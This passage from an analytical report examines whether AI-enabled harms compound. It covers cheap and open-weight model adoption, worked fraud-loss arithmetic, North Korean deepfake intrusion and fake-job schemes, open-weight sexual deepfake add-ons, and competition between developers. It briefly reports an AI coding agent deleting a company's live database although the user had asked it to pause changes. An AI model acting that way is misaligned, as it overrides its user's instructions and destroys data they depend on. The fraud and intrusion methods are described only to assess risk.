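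DeepSeek is the clearest case of a cheap model attracting new users. Misra and colleagues detected a sharp rise in AI use after DeepSeek launched its R1 model and free chatbot in January 2025. Microsoft (2026) estimated a year later that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It was also popular in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable. But most of these people used DeepSeek's free service rather than running the weights themselves. Their choice shows that price and availability matter, but a closed model offered on the same terms might have done as well.

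DeepSeek was also unusual. Liu, Huang and Wang found that several Chinese AI tools drew more than 90 per cent of their traffic from China. But a foreign company can download a Chinese model's weights and build on them without sending anyone to a Chinese website. Researchers who studied Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 16 per cent for American ones. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, because one engineer testing a model can download it more times than a bank that uses it to serve millions of customers.

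Access to a model's weights lets a country adapt the model and keep using it, which a cheap chatbot does not. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously built on Meta's Llama, released a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that it had trained further on South-East Asian languages. This gave it a model suited to local needs at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. The programme can keep using that model whatever Alibaba does next, even if Beijing's proposed export controls stop future models from reaching foreigners.

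The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends much the same approach to poorer countries. It advises them to adapt affordable "small AI", built for specific tasks, to local languages and needs instead of trying to build frontier models. But Singapore is a rich country with many engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how easily Zambia could do the same.

### What a cheap model doesn't provide

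A free model still needs computers to run on. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. Firms elsewhere can rent computing power from abroad, but they pay in foreign currency and depend on a good internet connection. Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and many firms that have it lose it for hours at a time.

Using a model in a language that is rare in its training data also tends to cost more, and the answers are likely to be worse. Hosts usually charge for each token, or piece of text, that a model processes, and a sentence in such a language often breaks into more tokens than the same sentence in English. Further training can improve the answers, but someone has to collect the text and pay for the work.

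The model may also be a small part of an AI system's cost. If a hospital spends $100,000 on an AI system for appointments, and $10,000 of that is for the model, a free model would cut the cost by only a tenth. The rest goes on cleaning up records, connecting software and training staff. A rich hospital is more likely to have tidy digital records already, and so to pay less for the same system. This is why the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that importing AI tools is not enough.

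Cheap models help businesses that use AI, such as a shop in Nairobi, but hurt American developers that have to match the low prices. The United States could therefore lose some of its lead in selling AI while its other industries gain from lower prices.

### Lasting advantage or a cheaper late start?

The best evidence that AI changes market share predates ChatGPT. Tania Babina and colleagues studied American firms between 2010 and 2018, measuring each firm's investment in AI by the number of AI specialists it employed. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by introducing new products, and the effect was strongest among firms that were already large. That supports the view that AI helps leading firms extend their lead. But those firms had to hire scarce experts and build their own systems, while a small firm today can rent a general-purpose model by the hour.

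People who expect early adopters to keep their advantage argue that each gain leads to the next. A firm that uses AI well earns more, collects data on what its customers want, and learns how to reorganise its work, and a rival can't get these benefits just by downloading a model. People who expect latecomers to catch up reply that the price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell roughly 280-fold. Latecomers can also copy what worked, as many African countries did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks.

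Suppose one firm spends $1 million on AI now and gains $400,000 a year, while its rival waits two years, spends $200,000 and then gains the same amount each year. The rival has saved $800,000 and missed $800,000 of gains, so the two end up level. The first firm comes out ahead if it has used those two years to win customers who stay, but falls behind if it has to rebuild its system because the models changed. The falling price of models doesn't by itself determine which firm does better, because much of the $1 million goes on staff and reorganisation, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast.

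In the past, getting a technology late seems often to have held countries back less than using it little. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that, over two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them grew. In their model, this pattern explains about 80 per cent of the growth in the income gap since 1820. The early figures for AI look similar. Chatbots became available almost everywhere within months, but there is a fiftyfold difference in visits.

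The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives a more hopeful forecast, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This depends on governments first closing the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. The warning that slow adopters will fall permanently behind is also a forecast. AI use does rise with income per head, with a correlation of 0.83 in Misra and colleagues' data, but the rich countries were rich long before generative AI existed. Nobody has yet shown that a country became richer than a similar one because it adopted AI sooner.

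## Do these effects make one another worse?

Tsipursky claims that the harms from deepfakes, agents, open weights and uneven adoption compound. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the effects are connected, as well as evidence for each one, because all four could cause harm without making one another worse.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraud attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Victims lose $100,000 a year in total. Now suppose that AI agents let the criminals make ten times as many attempts, and that deepfakes triple the success rate.

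| Total losses | Without deepfakes (1% succeed) | With deepfakes (3% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents (1,000 attempts) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| With agents (10,000 attempts) | $1 million | $3 million |

Agents alone add $900,000 and deepfakes alone add $200,000, so the separate increases sum to $1.1 million. Both together add $2.9 million. The other $1.8 million is the interaction, the loss that occurs only because criminals have both tools. Writing *L* for the total loss in each case, the general formula is:

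interaction = *L*(both) − *L*(agents only) − *L*(deepfakes only) + *L*(neither)

In this example, deepfakes triple the losses whether or not criminals have agents, so there is no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios. But tripling $1 million adds far more than tripling $100,000, so there is an interaction of $1.8 million when they are measured in dollars. Dollars are the better measure for a bank that has to cover the losses.

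The example assumes that criminals use both tools in the same attempts. If agents only sent emails and people made all the deepfake calls, the extra 9,000 attempts would succeed at the original rate. The total would be $1.2 million, and there would be no interaction.

It also assumes that the success rate stays at 3 per cent when people face ten times as many attempts. If they became warier and the rate fell to 1.2 per cent, the total would again be $1.2 million. Below that rate, the two effects would dampen each other.

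Automating phishing doesn't have to make each email less convincing. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts did equally well, while a generic scam email got 12 per cent. But the experiment didn't test whether people become harder to fool after hundreds of such emails.

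### The World Internet Conference report

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) comes close to Tsipursky's claim, stating that risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another" as they spread through tools, organisations and social networks. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the report in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group behind it, which included Chinese technology companies and foreign researchers.

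Most of the mechanisms described do not involve effects making one another worse. In a cascade, for example, an AI agent's mistake passes into the next task and then into a company's approvals or customer service. Another mechanism is shared dependence. Many banks rely on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, so one outage could disrupt them all. That would be serious, but the harm would come from a single failure.

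They come closest to describing an interaction when they remark that synthetic content and automated tools for distributing it may together spread false information. As in the fraud example, the material is more convincing and there are more copies of it. They don't estimate how much the combination adds.

Their individual cases don't show the effects interacting either. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a deepfake video falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform hosting the video removed it, and Connolly won.

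Qiao and colleagues also cite the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The count for the first eight months of 2026 was already above 4,600. They warn in a footnote that more records don't necessarily mean more incidents. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether one kind of incident made another worse, so their claim that the effects amplify one another rates as "argued" rather than "observed" on the scale from the start of this report.

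### Deepfakes as a way into networks

There is better evidence that fake video helps hackers break into computers. The FBI says a North Korean operation it calls FaceStealer stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the method.

The hackers took over the accounts of people in the cryptocurrency industry and invited their contacts to a video meeting on a fake Zoom or Teams page. When a target joined, they played webcam footage of earlier victims to make the meeting seem real. They then pretended they couldn't hear the target and sent a link that would supposedly fix the problem. The link installed malware, which let them steal cryptocurrency or use the target's access to other systems.

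The hackers also recorded the target's webcam and took over the target's accounts. This gave them a new face, chat histories and contacts to use in the next attack. Each break-in therefore made later deceptions easier, which led to more break-ins.

A small rise in the hackers' success rate can greatly increase the number of victims in such a loop. Suppose the hackers send 20 invitations from each stolen account and 4 per cent succeed. Each victim then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the chain reaches five people in total (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If the success rate rises to 4.5 per cent, each victim leads to 0.9 new ones and the total doubles to ten. At 5 per cent or more, the chain can keep going until the hackers run out of new contacts or somebody stops them.

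Deepfakes might provide that small improvement, but FaceStealer mostly relied on genuine footage. Greig reports that the hackers used deepfakes of prominent cryptocurrency figures only in some instances. The US Justice Department said the deepfakes made the scheme "even more effective", according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). This claim is plausible but isn't a measurement, and the hackers might have stolen most of the $400 million without deepfakes.

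The same trick could also weaken software that many companies use. The hackers nearly lured the maintainer of an important JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting. If they had taken over the maintainer's computer, they might have been able to insert malicious code into every program that used the library.

North Koreans also get into companies by applying for remote jobs under false identities. Nisos' *People, Process, Personas* describes a group of 22 people who submitted 166,893 applications in about nine months and received more than 21,645 interviews and 76 job offers. Roughly one application in eight led to an interview, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer, so a better disguise at the interview could be very valuable.

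This group relied mainly on other methods. It used AI to write CVs and coach applicants during interviews, and paid Americans to stand in for them. A smaller team, which also used AI at most stages, applied to more than 1,000 companies and received at least nine offers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*. As in the worked example, AI increased the number of attempts in both cases and probably helped some of them succeed. But nobody knows how many offers the applicants would have received without AI.

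Some job applicants seem to use deepfakes. Fortune (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike thinks North Korean workers "very likely" change their faces live in interviews, which would let one person apply for the same job several times. CrowdStrike's investigators saw these workers paying for deepfake services. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found face-swapped headshots linked to similar operations.

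A false employee doesn't always steal data. The group Nisos studied mostly wanted the salaries and avoided cybersecurity jobs that might have exposed it. But in IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments warn that such workers have also been involved in stealing sensitive information and cryptocurrency.

Attackers can also break in by impersonating someone over the telephone or in a voice message. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded attackers using AI-generated voices of senior American officials to try to get access to accounts. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that fraudulent calls began 11 per cent of the intrusions investigators examined, second only to software flaws at 32 per cent. Such calls began 23 per cent of intrusions into cloud systems, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

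Those percentages include calls by people using their own voices. SecurityWeek attributes the cloud figure largely to ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, criminal groups known for talking company staff into giving them access. Help-desk workers have often never heard the employee a caller claims to be, so a cloned voice may help the caller little. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) likewise ranks software flaws as the most common entry point, at 31 per cent of breaches.

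Investigators have observed people using deepfakes to enter networks, or at least strongly suspect it. There are still only arguments, not observations, about how much damage deepfakes add to what the same criminals could do with stolen accounts, real footage and hired stand-ins.

### Open-weight models and abusive deepfakes

Open-weight image generators have made sexual deepfakes much easier to produce. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 add-ons, small files that adapt an image generator to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the add-ons depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

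Realistic generation and open weights plausibly make each other more harmful. An abuser would have little use for an open-weight model that couldn't generate convincing images of people, and a well-run service would block many of the abuser's requests even if its model could.

The add-ons stay in circulation after one website removes them. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, the best-known site for sharing them, banned add-ons that depict real people. About two months later, 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

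How much harm open weights add depends on what abusers could do without them. The Grok scandal showed that a closed system with weak safeguards can cause the same kind of harm in front of a huge audience. Open weights matter most when closed services have good safeguards, because abusers then have more reason to switch to open models.

Downloadable models probably matter less for voice-cloning fraud. When Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning products from six companies in 2025, four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had consented. A fraudster who can use one of those services has little need to download a model.

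People use open-weight models to make sexual deepfakes, and they have downloaded the tools millions of times. The number of extra victims is unknown.

### Does mistrust slow adoption?

Bengio and colleagues suggest that misuse and malfunctions can discourage people from adopting AI. If so, deepfakes and security failures could also affect competitiveness. There are individual examples, such as Samsung, which banned its staff from using chatbots in 2023 after engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. But it is much less clear that mistrust has slowed adoption overall.

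People often use AI that they don't trust. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 per cent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, so mistrust is unlikely to be the main reason for low adoption in poorer countries. A lack of skills and internet access explains more of the gap in adoption.

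Employees may also ignore a cautious employer's rules on AI. Verizon found that the share of employees using AI tools without their employer's approval had tripled to 45 per cent, and that this had led to more data leaks. A company that bans chatbots after a leak may therefore know less about how its staff use them, and so find the next leak harder to prevent.

If mistrust did slow adoption, it could ease one of these problems while worsening another. A company that never gives an agent access to its email can't lose data through that agent, but it also misses any productivity gain. It might also be less secure if it refused to use AI to find flaws in its own software.

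The claim that mistrust lowers adoption still rests mostly on argument. Microsoft's latest adoption figures cover the second quarter of 2026, before the July disclosures about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and Black October. Later figures will be a better test, although adoption could keep growing even if the incidents put some people off.

### Competition between developers

Tsipursky's point about competitiveness concerns firms and countries that use AI. Competition between AI developers could affect security and containment more directly, because a developer in a hurry may test a model less or publish its weights to attract users.

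In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a powerful AI, in which each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams could increase the danger. Giving the teams more information about one another's progress could also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. The model shows that competition can increase the danger, but not by how much in practice.

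There is some evidence that competition weakens safety precautions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The same month, it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

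Competition also seems to have encouraged OpenAI to publish weights. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss that August, though competition did not stop it from first postponing the release to run more safety tests.

Other developers have slowed down too. Anthropic paused some of its training after the July 2026 disclosures, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

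Competition has been observed to influence some decisions. The further claim that less testing has caused more harm still rests on argument rather than observation. The agent incidents of July 2026 are poor evidence for it because they happened during testing.

### Effects that work against one another

Distrust of recordings can protect people from fraud. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Such doubt inconveniences honest callers, but it also lowers the success rate in the worked example below 3 per cent.

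A person needs to be suspicious of the right things, though. FaceStealer's victims thought they were meeting people they knew, and the invitations came from those people's real accounts, so being wary of strangers wouldn't have helped. Calling the apparent sender on a known number before clicking anything would have been safer.

Companies can also make impersonation more expensive. In IC3's July alert, governments recommend stricter identity checks, including in-person interviews, but also say that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins, who may even meet an employer face to face. Stand-ins defeat some of the checks, but they have to be paid, and each can attend only one interview at a time. In one arrangement Nisos describes, the American who posed as the employee probably took half the salary.

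Attacks can also lead to better security. American authorities seized the cloud systems behind FaceStealer, along with more than 900 webcam videos of victims. Unless the hackers kept copies, they have less material for new attacks. Cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October, a theft the FBI blames on another North Korean group. It isn't known whether FaceStealer played a part in that theft.

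These responses haven't yet produced a clear overall improvement. Google Cloud found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days. Defenders may have improved, but more slowly than attackers.

Competition can also reward caution. A business that uses an agent for its email wants one that strangers can't hijack, so a developer can win customers by making its agent harder to hijack. This may be why GLM-5.2 resisted prompt injection so well in CAISI's tests. But customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people, so competition is more likely to reduce prompt injection than sexual deepfakes or attacks on hospitals. This argument is based on incentives, and one model's test results support it only weakly.

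### Interaction or a shared cause?

General progress in AI could make all these problems grow together even if none of them affected the others. The same advances help developers make more realistic video, more capable agents and better open-weight models. Suppose that in a year, better models double losses from deepfake fraud to $20 million and losses from hacking by agents to $10 million. If deepfakes disappeared, hacking by agents would still cause $10 million of losses.

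To show an interaction, researchers would need to change one factor and see whether the effect of the other changed. A company could do this safely with simulated fraud, sending some employees one fake request a month and others ten, and using an ordinary voice for half of each group and a clone of a manager's voice for the other half. The four groups would match the four cells in the worked example's table. If the clones still tripled the success rate among people who got ten requests, the two effects on total losses would multiply, as they do in that example. If those people had learned to check every request, the two effects would dampen each other.

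Sudden changes outside the laboratory can provide similar evidence. When X restricted Grok's image editing, some abusers may have switched to open-weight generators and others may have stopped. A study could compare the number of new victims before and after the change, both in places it affected and in places it didn't. This would help show how much abuse open weights add when a closed service becomes stricter, but it would require reliable counts of victims, which don't exist.

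Researchers can't use incident databases to tell whether deepfakes have raised the success rate of attacks, because the databases mostly record attacks that succeeded and came to public attention. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attempts. Reports of near misses would help, but Qiao and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

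Breach statistics can also group different uses of AI under one label, which is a further problem. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches in a study by IBM, 56 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure includes both deepfake impersonation and AI-assisted malware. Even a breach that involved both wouldn't show that the combination mattered, since the attacker might have succeeded with either one alone, or with neither.

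The FBI may now have better data than any public database. If the systems it seized from FaceStealer show which meetings included a deepfake and which led to a theft, investigators could compare the success rates with and without deepfakes. They would have to allow for which targets the hackers used deepfakes on. If the hackers saved deepfakes for the most cautious people, a simple comparison would make deepfakes look less effective than they were.
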